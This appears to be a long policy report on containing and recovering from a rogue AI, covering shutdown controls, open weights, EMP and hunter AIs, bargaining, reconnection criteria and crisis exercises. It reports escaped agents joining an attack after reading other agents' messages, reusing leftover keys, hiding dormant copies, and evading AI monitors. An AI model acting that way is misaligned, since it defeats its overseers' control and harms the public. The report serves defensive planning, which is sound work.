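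Barnett and colleagues list limiting a rogue AI's spread as one requirement for an emergency shutdown. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelance platforms could check more carefully that their customers are real people. Security teams could look for weaknesses before the AI uses them, and publicity campaigns could urge people not to cooperate with it. Identity checks would do little against the agent on leased hardware, because it hides behind a customer whose identity the provider has already verified.

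Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down an AI system confined to data centers, but they don't know whether a shutdown is feasible for one that has spread widely across personal computers. The Brown paper is consistent with their view of data centers, since the obstacles it finds are mostly legal and institutional.

### Which controls exist and which are only designs

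Controls on AI chips and data centers could make several of these problems easier to solve. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded how ready the technology was for each proposal. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means the proposal has no working prototype.

| Control | Readiness | How it could help in an emergency |
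|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Shows who bought suitable hardware |
| Inspecting and monitoring data centers | High | Shows where the hardware is now |
| Restrictions at the data center, such as kill switches for chips | High | Stops processors from inside the facility |
| Moving AI chips into a few registered data centers | Medium | Leaves fewer places to search |
| Protecting weights from theft | Medium | Makes copies elsewhere less likely |
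| Chips with built-in location tracking | Low | Reveals hardware that has moved |
| Chips with built-in monitoring or limits on use | Low | Restricts a processor even if its owner is uncooperative |
| Monitoring or restricting home computers | Low | Helps against copies outside data centers |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low | Makes stolen weights hard to use |

A control can have a high grade even if no one has put it in place. Governments could inspect data centers with existing technology, but they would need the legal power, the inspectors and a list of sites. The grade for restrictions at the data center covers several measures that may not be equally ready, including limits on the connections between processors and attempts to identify what the processors are doing from outside measurements. Barnett and colleagues call their grades preliminary, and some of the technology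 may have advanced since 2025.

Based on these grades, responders would have to rely mainly on people inside the data center. An operator can already switch off a server or a whole building. Controls built into the chip would work without the operator's help, but they were still designs. They would also take years to make much difference, because most would reach data centers only as companies replaced their old processors.

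### What openly released weights change

Publishing a model's weights removes the third step of the ladder, because the developer can't control other people's copies. There is also no complete list of who has the model. Barnett and colleagues think it becomes very hard to prevent people from using a powerful model after its weights reach the public or malicious actors. They suggest limiting the release of models with high-risk capabilities, a measure they grade as technically easy, or preventing people from training such models. They give a low grade to another idea, creating models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

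Eradication would be harder too. A court could order a data center to delete the rogue AI's files, but the original model would still be available for download. A dormant copy might therefore not need to include the full model, so responders couldn't rely on searching for very large files. Websites could stop offering the model during an emergency, but people who had already downloaded it would still have it.

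Small models with published weights also weaken the case for focusing on data centers. Barnett and colleagues hope that governments could exempt home computers from any monitoring, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous activities need very little computing power. Officials who waited until then would have to either search far more intrusively or leave many possible hiding places unchecked.

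Restricting publication also hinders defenders. Hugging Face used a downloadable model to analyze the July attack because the safety filters on commercial models interfered with the work. Under stricter rules, a victim in the same position might need the developer's permission, or special access arranged in advance, to investigate its own break-in.

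## Electromagnetic pulse, AI built to remove AI, and recovery

If a rogue AI has spread too widely for responders to shut down its data centers one by one, they may consider more drastic measures, such as destroying electronics over a huge area or releasing another AI to fight the first. Vermeer complained in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how well they would work. He assessed both, along with an internet shutdown, in a RAND analysis. After either measure, people would still face the slower work of finding dormant copies, deciding when to reconnect and restoring services.

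### Nuclear explosions in space

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is the burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. Its fastest and most intense part, called E1, does most of the damage to electronics. A later part, E2, resembles lightning, and the slow final part, E3, can damage power lines and the equipment connected to them. Vermeer focuses on E1 because the aim would be to destroy the computers the AI runs on.

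E1 creates a sudden voltage in anything that conducts electricity. The benchmark for the strongest field at ground level is 50,000 volts per meter, so an antenna one centimeter long would receive about

$$50{,}000\ \text{V/m} \times 0.01\ \text{m} = 500\ \text{V}$$

which could permanently damage the small components attached to it. Longer wires collect more energy, so a device on a long cable is more vulnerable. The damage also depends on which way the wires point and whether the device is switched on. Using a bigger bomb hardly helps, because above a certain size the field stops getting much stronger.

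Buildings weaken the pulse considerably. Metal siding without windows provides 20 decibels of shielding, which cuts the field inside to a tenth of its strength, so the same antenna would receive about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry block less, but still a significant amount. Surge protectors and the static electricity protections in many modern devices also help. Vermeer suspects that the way companies build large computing facilities, the most likely targets, may shield them especially well. The power grid would be more exposed because its lines are very long.

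He argues that a HEMP attack would make sense only if four assumptions held. The first is that the pulse would do enough damage to the electronics that matter. Shielding and design vary so much that nobody could be sure of this without setting off a real pulse. In 1962, a US nuclear test high above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, but that is poor evidence of how a pulse would affect modern processors inside a data center.

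The attacker would also need enough weapons and missiles. To produce the strongest fields, a warhead has to explode less than about 100 kilometers up. Its pulse would then cover more than a million square kilometers, but would exceed 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer supposes that the attack had to cover 10% of the world's 150 million square kilometers of land:

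$$\frac{0.10 \times 150{,}000{,}000\ \text{km}^2}{100{,}000\ \text{km}^2} = 150\ \text{detonations}$$

The 10% is only an illustration, and he estimated the area per detonation from a published graph, so the answer is rough. Covering the contiguous United States would take about 50 to 100 detonations, with pauses of unknown length between them, because each explosion ionizes the atmosphere and weakens the next pulse until the air recovers. Targeting particular data centers would take far fewer warheads. But if officials knew which data centers to target, they could cut the power to those sites instead, with much less harm to everyone else.

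Third, the attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI system with shielded robots or good backups might recover while its opponents were still without electricity, phones and computers. Dormant copies on unplugged drives with no long cables attached would probably be among the targets least exposed to the pulse, and they are also the hardest copies to find.

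The last assumption is that other nuclear powers would not retaliate. Their officials would see American missiles launch and warheads explode overhead, then lose much of their own power and communications, just as they would if the United States were trying to blind them before a larger attack. Vermeer thinks that without prior communication and a credible signal of intent, even partner countries might respond with nuclear weapons. A warning could help, but leaders in Moscow or Beijing would have to believe it quickly, and they would know that a capable AI might have forged it.

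Vermeer thinks that the four assumptions may be extremely unlikely to all hold, and that HEMP may not be a viable option. After a brief look, he left out high-powered microwave weapons and missile strikes on power stations because they would be hard to use on a global scale.

### Programs that crowd out or hunt a rogue AI

Vermeer considers counter-AI programs more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, though he calls them highly speculative. He describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto computers available to the rogue AI and use up their processing power on pointless calculations. A "hunter/killer AI" would spread to the machines running the rogue AI and remove it.

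The growth model with limited hardware gives an idea of how differently these would work. In that model, the number of copies settles at

$$N^* = K\left(1 - \frac{r}{b}\right)$$

where, as before, there are $K = 10{,}000$ suitable machines, the copying rate $b$ is 0.10 and the removal rate $r$ is 0.05. That gives 5,000 copies. Vermin that took over half the machines would reduce $K$ to 5,000 and the population to 2,500. They would not eliminate it, and the owners of those machines would lose the use of them as well. A hunter would raise $r$ instead. If it raised the removal rate to 0.25, the number of copies would fall from 5,000 to about one in 55 days.

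Both programs would need to break into computers. Vermeer assumes that people could develop this ability, because the rogue AI would already have it. The vermin would also have to adapt as the AI fought back, and ideally they would contain an off switch so that people could remove them later. But the rogue AI might find and use the switch. Vermeer regards the switch as optional, since stopping the AI might matter more than removing the vermin afterward.

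A more basic problem is that a hunter would have to outmaneuver an adaptable opponent on unfamiliar machines, while Vermeer's proposal starts from tool AI, meaning narrow systems with little or no freedom to act on their own. Vermeer doubts that a hunter could be strong enough to do this and still remain under human control. Gruetzemacher expects that it would need to be about as unconstrained as the rogue AI. However, the hunter's owners could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to rely on hijacked machines. Vermeer thinks this large advantage might make up for the limits that people placed on the hunter.

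If people lost control of a hunter AI, they would face a second rogue AI, and this one would have excellent hardware. Even an obedient hunter could do serious harm, as the Welchia worm did in 2003 when it hunted another worm. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, a summary of the Vox article, also raises the possibility that the original rogue AI would turn the hunter to its own advantage. It might not need to hack the hunter to do so. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack unrelated to their assigned tasks after they found other agents' messages.

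A simple model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes how AI monitors could fail when they come from the population they are watching. Aligned systems leave a share $x_a$ of their resources to humans, and misaligned ones keep it. Monitors catch a misaligned system with probability $q$ and take away a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. Misaligned systems spread if

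$$\sigma q < x_a, \qquad q = q_0(1 - z)$$

where $z$ is the share of the population that is already misaligned and $q_0$ is the detection rate when none of it is. Suppose that $q_0$ is 0.8, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $x_a$ is 0.3. At first the expected penalty is 0.4, which outweighs the gain of 0.3, and misaligned systems die out. But if something pushes their share above 25%, the penalty drops below 0.3 and they take over. The model concerns an economy of AI systems and not a fight over hijacked computers, and these values are invented. It still suggests that a hunter should not be based on the same model as its target, since whatever went wrong with one could go wrong with the other.

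Today's AI monitors also miss many attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic's missed half of 40 specially designed simulated attacks on all ten tries. An AI with similar blind spots, built to remove a hostile AI, would remove the copies that are easy to detect and leave the others to multiply.

A safer AI for removing a hostile AI would work more like the update that German police used to remove Emotet. It would not spread by itself, and a person would approve each group of machines before it acted on them. This approach would be slower and would work only where responders already had access.

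Vermeer and Gruetzemacher also disagree about when to use these programs. In Vermeer's example sequence, counter-AI programs come before an internet shutdown. Gruetzemacher would rather use them after containment, because they can't immediately cut off the power, networks and computers that the AI needs. But if officials had already disconnected a region, staff would have to install the programs on each machine by hand or reopen some connections, which the rogue AI could also try to use.

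### Deterrence and bargaining

Vermeer considers only technical measures, so he leaves out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade a rogue AI. He thinks such attempts are probably critical parts of a wider strategy.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard theory of why wars happen. Fighting destroys things both sides want, so there is usually some bargain each would prefer to a war. Suppose an AI system and humanity are competing for resources worth 100, the AI has a 30% chance of winning them all, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI should accept any share above 20, and humans should be willing to give up as much as 40. Both would do better with any deal between those figures than with a war. But if the AI believes its chance of winning is 60%, it will demand at least 50, and there is no longer a deal both sides would accept.

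Goldstein thinks disagreements of this kind are especially likely with AI, because people are bad at measuring what AI systems can do and the two sides may interpret the same evidence differently. An AI system whose power is growing will also soon be able to demand better terms, which makes its promises today hard to trust. The two sides may also struggle to agree on limits to the fighting. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities, for example, but that kind of deal may not work with an AI system that has no cities. The theory applies only if the two sides are roughly matched. Goldstein compares a vastly stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who has no reason to negotiate.

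Bargaining is therefore most likely to work with a relatively weak system. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris argue that an AI powerful enough to take over would probably refuse a deal, but that a weaker one might accept because it has no better option. They mainly propose paying such systems to reveal that they are misaligned. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* similarly concludes that commitments are most likely to work if people make them while they still have leverage.

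*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends buying things that people can check immediately. Responders might offer a captured copy of the AI something in return for the locations of the other copies. They could check each location on the list, but not whether the list was complete, and a copy trying to protect the others would leave some out.

The same post suggests a sanctuary for escaped AI systems that would rather retire on an allowance than try to take over. Rewarding escape might encourage more escapes. A reader also objected that a technology company has no authority to negotiate for its government or for humanity. The author largely agreed and would be happy to see governments negotiate instead.

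Persuading a hostile AI looks much less promising. The Russian transhumanist Alexey Turchin has written an open letter to such an AI, arguing among other things that it may be living in a simulation where people are testing its benevolence. According to proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, he gives the effort about a 1% chance of turning a very powerful AI friendly.

### What is left after containment

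After containment, some copies may still be running on disconnected machines, and others may be dormant. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, an AI hides pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices before the crisis, and these pieces restart it once people begin to lift the restrictions. The AI would have to plan far ahead and gain access to a great many devices. It would run very slowly on them, but it would know why its first attempt had failed.

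The problem can also return through backups, because an organization that wipes its computers will usually restore them from saved copies, which may include whatever the AI left there. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped its tests 54 days after its agents first reached the internet, so a backup made a week before the tests stopped would not have been safe. Going back two months would be safer, but a hospital would then lose two months of patient records. It could instead restore only the records and reinstall all its software from the original suppliers.

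Restoring an old system can also bring back old passwords and keys. In the OpenAI incident, a second group of agents regained control using keys the first group had left behind. Before responders reconnect a system, they therefore need to replace every credential it accepts that the AI might have seen.

Gruetzemacher calls this stage threat neutralization. It may be fairly simple after an accident, for instance if shutting down the systems' means of coordinating stops the harmful behavior. He recommends restarting systems in a "safe mode" that runs little besides diagnostics, and suggests that AI data centers may need a version designed for loss of control. In practice, staff might unplug each machine's network cable, start it from a trusted disk, and examine its storage before letting its usual software run. They would need to prepare the disks beforehand and keep them offline.

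The surest remedy proposed against a hostile AI is to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely. For example, officials could restore power but keep networks disconnected, including people's own devices. If they had contained the AI by cutting the power, they could disconnect the networks before turning the electricity back on. However, the AI would probably stay quiet, and reconnecting would become very tempting as months passed without an incident.

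Replacing the network and computing hardware would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, without giving up the internet for good. How realistic this is depends on which hardware people have to replace. If the AI could run on only 10,000 servers, replacing them at $300,000 each would cost $3 billion, less than the estimated $5.4 billion that the faulty CrowdStrike update cost large US companies in 2024. Replacing billions of phones and home computers would not be feasible for years. The new machines would also need clean software and data, or the AI would end up on them too.

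### What would justify reconnecting

A quiet network is weak evidence that the AI is gone, so responders need to estimate how many copies they have missed.

Biologists have a method for counting fish that could help. Two teams search the same region in different ways. One might examine the files stored on each machine, while the other works from purchase records, electricity use and sign-in logs to decide which machines to take apart. Suppose the first team finds 40 copies and the second finds 30, and that 20 of these are the same. The second team found half of the copies that the first team had found, so it probably found about half of all the copies:

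$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two teams' counts and $m$ is the overlap. Together the teams have found 50 different copies, so about 10 remain, and it is too early to reconnect. If they had found 48 and 49, with 47 in common, the estimate would be 50 copies, the same number they had found.

The estimate will be too low if some copies are so well hidden that both methods tend to miss them. Responders could test for this by having a third group hide harmless marked files on some of the machines and seeing how many the searchers find. The test would still understate the problem if the AI's copies were better hidden than the group's files.

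A reasonable case for reconnecting a region would include most of the following:

- Responders know how the AI got in and have closed that route.
- They have replaced the passwords and keys it could have reached.
- Two independent searches suggest that very few copies remain, or none.
- A small part of the region has been back online for some time under close monitoring, with no sign of the AI.
- Network operators have practiced disconnecting the region again and know how long it takes.

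Officials will also have to weigh the cost of waiting. Another week of isolation is worthwhile if

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much the extra week of searching would reduce the chance of a relapse, $L$ is the damage a relapse would do, and $C$ is the cost of the week. If a week offline costs a region $500 million and a relapse would cost $10 billion, the search has to reduce the chance of a relapse by more than 5 percentage points to justify the delay. If operators could isolate the region again so quickly that a relapse would cost only $2 billion, the extra week would have to reduce it by more than 25 points. A well-rehearsed second disconnection therefore lets officials end the first one sooner.

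This reasoning suits a swarm of modest agents, where a relapse starts small. It is much less safe for a very capable system that nearly took over, because there might not be a second chance to disconnect it.

### Restoring services

Gruetzemacher expects supply chains to suffer severely if digital infrastructure is down for days. He names governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains as the most important things to restore, but does not rank them. The order sketched below is based on which services depend on which others.

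| Stage | What to restore | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contact between government, responders, power companies and hospitals | Radios, charged batteries, printed contact lists |
| 2 | Electricity, water and medical equipment | Staff who can run them by hand, with the controls kept off the internet |
| 3 | Payments, and deliveries of food, fuel and medicine | Checked machines on a small, separate network |
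| 4 | Ordinary internet access, one region at a time | The evidence for reconnecting |
| 5 | Data centers full of AI processors | Completed diagnostics and a way to switch them off on site |

AI data centers come last in the recovery because a surviving copy of the hostile AI could do best there. The delay would be hard on companies and hospitals that had come to rely on AI, and some would need to be able to work without it for weeks.

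The first stage is harder than it looks because many phone systems now run over the internet. During Iran's shutdown in January 2026, even text messages nearly disappeared. Radio and satellite phones would still work for small numbers of people, and couriers could carry removal tools and trusted disks to each site. After a HEMP attack, many radios and generators might work only if someone had stored them in shielded containers. For decades, the US military has had standards for shielding its most critical equipment.

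People would also need to verify whom they were talking to. A rogue AI with access to a transmitter might imitate a minister's voice and order a power plant to reconnect. Agencies could guard against this with secret codes exchanged in person beforehand. A one-time pad, which uses a random key to make encryption unbreakable, would also keep the messages private. At 1,000 characters a day, a year's worth of key would take less than half a megabyte. It would be harder to deliver the key to every power plant, hospital and network operator before anyone needed it, and to keep it off connected computers.

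Gruetzemacher also warns against a recovery that restores infrastructure but concentrates power or rules out future choices. The same few officials and companies might control the networks, the checks and the order in which people got services back, and they might be slow to give up that control.

### Why preparation makes a shutdown more likely

Stocks of food and medicine give responders more time. If pharmacies in an isolated region have enough insulin for five days and the search for dormant copies takes two weeks, officials will have to reconnect early, arrange deliveries through the cordon or let people die. With a month's supply, they could finish the search before reconnecting the region.

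Preparation also affects whether officials order a shutdown. In the earlier example about false alarms, officials needed three independent checks before shutting down a data center at a cost of $80 million. If backup systems halved that cost, a 40% chance that the alarm was real would justify a shutdown, and two checks would be enough to reach 40%. Officials could then act sooner, while there were fewer copies of the AI to remove.

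Gruetzemacher extends the argument to deterrence. A threat to shut down networks or power won't deter an AI system that expects officials to hold back because of the harm a shutdown would cause. The threat would be more credible if the country could clearly survive the shutdown. That added credibility could matter only for a system that weighs its chances before it acts, and would make no difference in an accident.

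Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, although no government has acted on their work. His list also includes medicine and electricity, and he notes that places with cold winters could be especially vulnerable to a loss of natural gas. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this kind of planning in the United States. The public does not know whether its plans could cope with losing infrastructure nationwide, and Gruetzemacher suspects they might not.

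It may be difficult to persuade governments to pay for stocks they might never use. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) gives them a more ordinary reason to prepare. He expects smaller AI accidents to become a regular part of life, and argues that countries and companies that withstand them well could end up ahead of rivals that adopted AI sooner. He cites a survey of companies already using AI in which only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. He wants households, companies and local governments to share the work of preparing, modeled on civil defense and the preparations for terrorism after September 11, 2001. His argument rests on hypothetical futures rather than measurements, but most of what he recommends would also help in a flood or an ordinary blackout.

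Making shutdowns more bearable would also make it easier for officials to order one on a false alarm or for political reasons. A country that builds up its stocks should therefore tighten the rules on who can order a shutdown and how soon a court must review it.

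## What crisis exercises found

Officials would have to decide under pressure whether to isolate a region or shut down a data center, and few have faced that choice. Tabletop exercises let them practice. Participants take on roles in an invented crisis and talk through what they would do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented exercise about a rogue AI, which RAND calls Robot Insurgency.

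### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

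In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set about a week later, the players received confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

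| Run | Current or former US officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The officials came from the intelligence community and from departments including State, Treasury and War (formerly Defense), and some had been deputy secretaries. But they made up only 17 of the 50 players, and 11 of them were in the last run, so the other three runs mostly show what analysts think officials should do. Smith and colleagues combine the four discussions and don't list each group's final recommendations, so readers can't tell whether the officials chose differently from the analysts.

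### Why the players wanted to know who was responsible

The players' preferred response depended mainly on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilize to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
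| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Vital partner |
| Not yet known | Strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate suspect data centers, plan how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles | None |

The players considered many of these responses mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking it to cooperate closely on network security. A wrong choice in the first turn would also be hard to reverse. If American forces had spent a week preparing to fight China, Chinese leaders would have good reason to suspect a trick when Washington announced that an AI was to blame and asked for help.

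A simple calculation shows how sure officials should be before they retaliate. Let $B$ be the benefit of retaliating now instead of waiting, if the suspected state is guilty, and $D$ the damage from retaliating if it is innocent. Retaliating now makes sense only if the probability $p$ that the state is guilty satisfies

$$p > \frac{D}{B + D}$$

If wrongly attacking a nuclear power would do 20 times as much damage as a justified attack would do good, officials should be at least 95% sure that it is responsible before they retaliate. Waiting gives a rogue AI time to spread, but officials can start containing the original attack before they decide whether to retaliate, because the measures in the last row of the table make sense whoever is responsible. The players called these "no-regret" options.

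I think attribution matters less for containment than the players' discussions suggest. Isolating a data center that is sending out attacks would help whether the attacker was a foreign army, a criminal or a rogue AI. Attribution matters far more for military action and diplomacy, where the main danger is attacking a country whose help the United States needs.

Officials would also need to know where the agents came from, even if nobody was directing them. The players wanted a way to identify the agents' origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. If the agents had escaped from an American company, asking China for help would mean admitting that an American product was damaging Chinese networks. The longer Washington waited to admit this, the less China might trust the rest of its account.

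Even when the players knew a rogue AI was responsible, they did not fully trust China. All four groups considered cooperation with China vital and wanted a back channel set up before any crisis. But players worried that China or another state would exploit the chaos, and asked for ways to deter this. Moving forces to deter China could look much like preparing to attack it, so deterrence could conflict with cooperation.

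### What the players lacked

The players wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure before the agents reached it, but they did not know whether the government could do this and had no list of what was most at risk. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too general for an official to use in deciding which water plant to disconnect first. They also asked how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, but had no estimates.

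All four groups wanted to shut down robots, vehicles and other machines that the agents might have infected. Players thought the government was poorly equipped to do this and would need help from the companies, many of them foreign, that make and operate the machines. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case the agents had compromised the software. Two groups discussed how such switches might threaten security and civil rights.

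The government also lacked the expertise to study the agents. Players wanted to capture copies and analyze them quickly, but noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies. They disagreed about whether the government should build its own team or arrange in advance to borrow one from the AI companies. They also wanted rules of engagement for this kind of opponent, and specialists who could work out what the silent agents were trying to achieve.

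In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who co-wrote the RAND report, doubts that a nuclear pulse is viable, so the players' interest in it mainly reflects how few options they had.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public but did not settle what citizens should do. Some players thought the threat might justify asking people to destroy machines that the agents could use. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment that responders needed and make the damage worse.

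All four groups recommended measures that would require coordinating with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Players in only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed to do this, and asked for secure communications that would still work.

Many players thought that existing capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. As Smith and colleagues explain, this pessimism came from how far the agents had spread in the scenario. The players never got to respond in the first hours, when a rogue AI might have had only a few copies.

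### Private exercises at AI companies

AI companies are holding their own exercises but have published almost nothing about them. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They expected it to be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The story, which Ya Libnan also published as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), relies mostly on unnamed insiders.

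Little about the exercises is on the record. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's teams hold "preparedness exercises" covering a range of scenarios, and said the company does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. The spokesperson did not mention a rogue AI. Anthropic declined to comment.

The unnamed insiders say the planning includes worst-case scenarios in which a swarm of agents escapes from a company's test environment or a criminal finds a new use for a public model. But the main effort goes into educating members of Congress. The executives expect a public backlash and want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterward. Many insiders expect a major event within 6 to 12 months, or by about October 2027. Neither they nor the companies have published any evidence for that forecast.

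Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* and Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident and are reportedly preparing for the aftermath* repeat the Axios account, so they do not confirm it independently. Digital Trends also attributes a recent attack on two South Korean banks to "rogue AI agents", whereas Axios describes a human hacker who allegedly used AI tools. If reporters can confuse the two when summarizing a published article, officials could easily do so during a crisis. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster* quotes a dissenter, Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who calls the idea of a swarm taking over the internet "far-fetched".

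Preparing for angry legislators is sensible for a company, but it does nothing to stop an escaped agent. The public would benefit more if AI companies practiced sharing evidence with victims, which was slow after the Hugging Face attack. Some companies may already practice this, but they have not said how long it took or what went wrong.

### Other simulated crises

Most other exercises on AI and security have dealt with criminals, hostile states or compromised software. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated incident involving an AI system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. CISA did not disclose what the incident was, which is normal for such exercises (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia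 join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran a much larger exercise around an AI summit, with 200 professionals of 20 nationalities (ANSSI, 2025). Its two scenarios concerned attacks on the suppliers and components behind AI systems.

Three European exercises come closer to the problem of an AI that nobody can withdraw from use. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, someone released an equally capable model with published weights and few safeguards, so the officials could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

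The officials in the exercise had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and spent time debating whether they were in one. They had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. In a real loss of control, a government that had invested heavily in an AI company might hesitate to act against it for the same reason. International negotiations were too slow to help during the simulated crisis.

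RAND has run more games about losing control of AI. Its *Infinite Potential* report on the subject draws on 26 games with five scenarios, held between June 2025 and February 2026.

Some of the same weaknesses appear in games where no AI has escaped. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" describes seven games in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI, first with propaganda and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond, and state and local officials lacked clear communication with federal agencies. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) describes a wargame about attacks on power, water and transport during a war abroad. That game also showed that federal authority was unclear, and that emergency services were designed for short disasters in a single region. Governments could therefore fix some of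 these problems without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

### What an exercise can and cannot show

Exercises are good at exposing gaps in a plan. If no player knows who can order a data center to disconnect, the government probably has a real problem, even if the scenario is unlikely. Players may also discover that two departments each expect the other to act, or that an order depends on information only a company has. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), game designer Yuna Wong says games bring out differences in how people see the same events.

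More runs reveal more gaps. If a fraction $g$ of groups would notice a particular problem, the chance that at least one of $n$ groups notices it is

$$1 - (1 - g)^n$$

A problem that only one group in 20 would notice has a 19% chance of coming up in four runs of an exercise and a 74% chance in 26. A problem that comes up only once may still be serious, as the compromised telephone networks show.

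Agreement among the players is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four Robot Insurgency groups heard nearly the same story and RAND mostly invited people who already worked on AI or national security. The details of a story can also influence players' choices. Wong recalls an earlier game about China and autonomous weapons that became "a different game" once humans began to die. The 26 deaths in Los Angeles may have made the Robot Insurgency players more willing to take drastic action, but nobody ran a version without them for comparison.

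Repeating a game does not remove this problem. One lesson Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures, was that races between AI developers are destabilizing. The sessions show how people behave under that game's rules. If the rules made racing more profitable than it really is, players would race too much in every session.

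An exercise of this kind also can't show whether a measure would work. RAND wrote both turns of Robot Insurgency in advance and nobody played the AI, so a group that isolated the right data centers in the first turn would still have found the agents all over the world in the second. The players received firm confirmation that AI agents were responsible, which real officials might not get for weeks, if at all, so they did not have to decide how to treat China while only 60% sure of the cause.

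Exercises also provide no evidence of how likely a rogue AI is. RAND chose this scenario because the possible harm is very large, and says it is unclear how a loss of control might happen. Players may still come away thinking a catastrophe is more probable after spending two hours imagining one.

Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with improvements, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly or a prepared plan to criticize. Comparing these runs with the originals could show whether better information changes what officials choose. Testing whether officials could carry out their choices would require practice on real machines. A cloud company could hide a harmless program on some of its own servers, then time how long its staff took to find every copy, get permission to act and shut them down. The program would not resist, so a real rogue AI would probably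 take longer to remove.

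## What companies and governments have in place

If an AI agent escaped, its developer would probably be in the best position to stop it. The company could act much faster if it had already settled who may take a model offline, on what evidence, and who decides when that person is unavailable. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organization that promotes safe practices for advanced AI, looked for published plans of this kind from five American companies and found very little.

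### What AI companies have published

Guidelight reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI against six priority practices from its own standard for controlling AI, using only public material, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian summary of a TechCrunch report. The practices include logging and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, suspending work when monitors flag more suspicious behavior, letting outsiders check the arrangements, and publishing the results. The main concern was what a company does after it notices something wrong. The company could revoke the model's access, restrict its activities, suspend its work or switch it off, and a plan would state when to take each step.

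OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5. After safety incidents, it had repeatedly stopped work, including internal development and training, and had described what had to happen before the work resumed. But even OpenAI had no formal public plan for the next incident. Google and xAI scored lower, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest.

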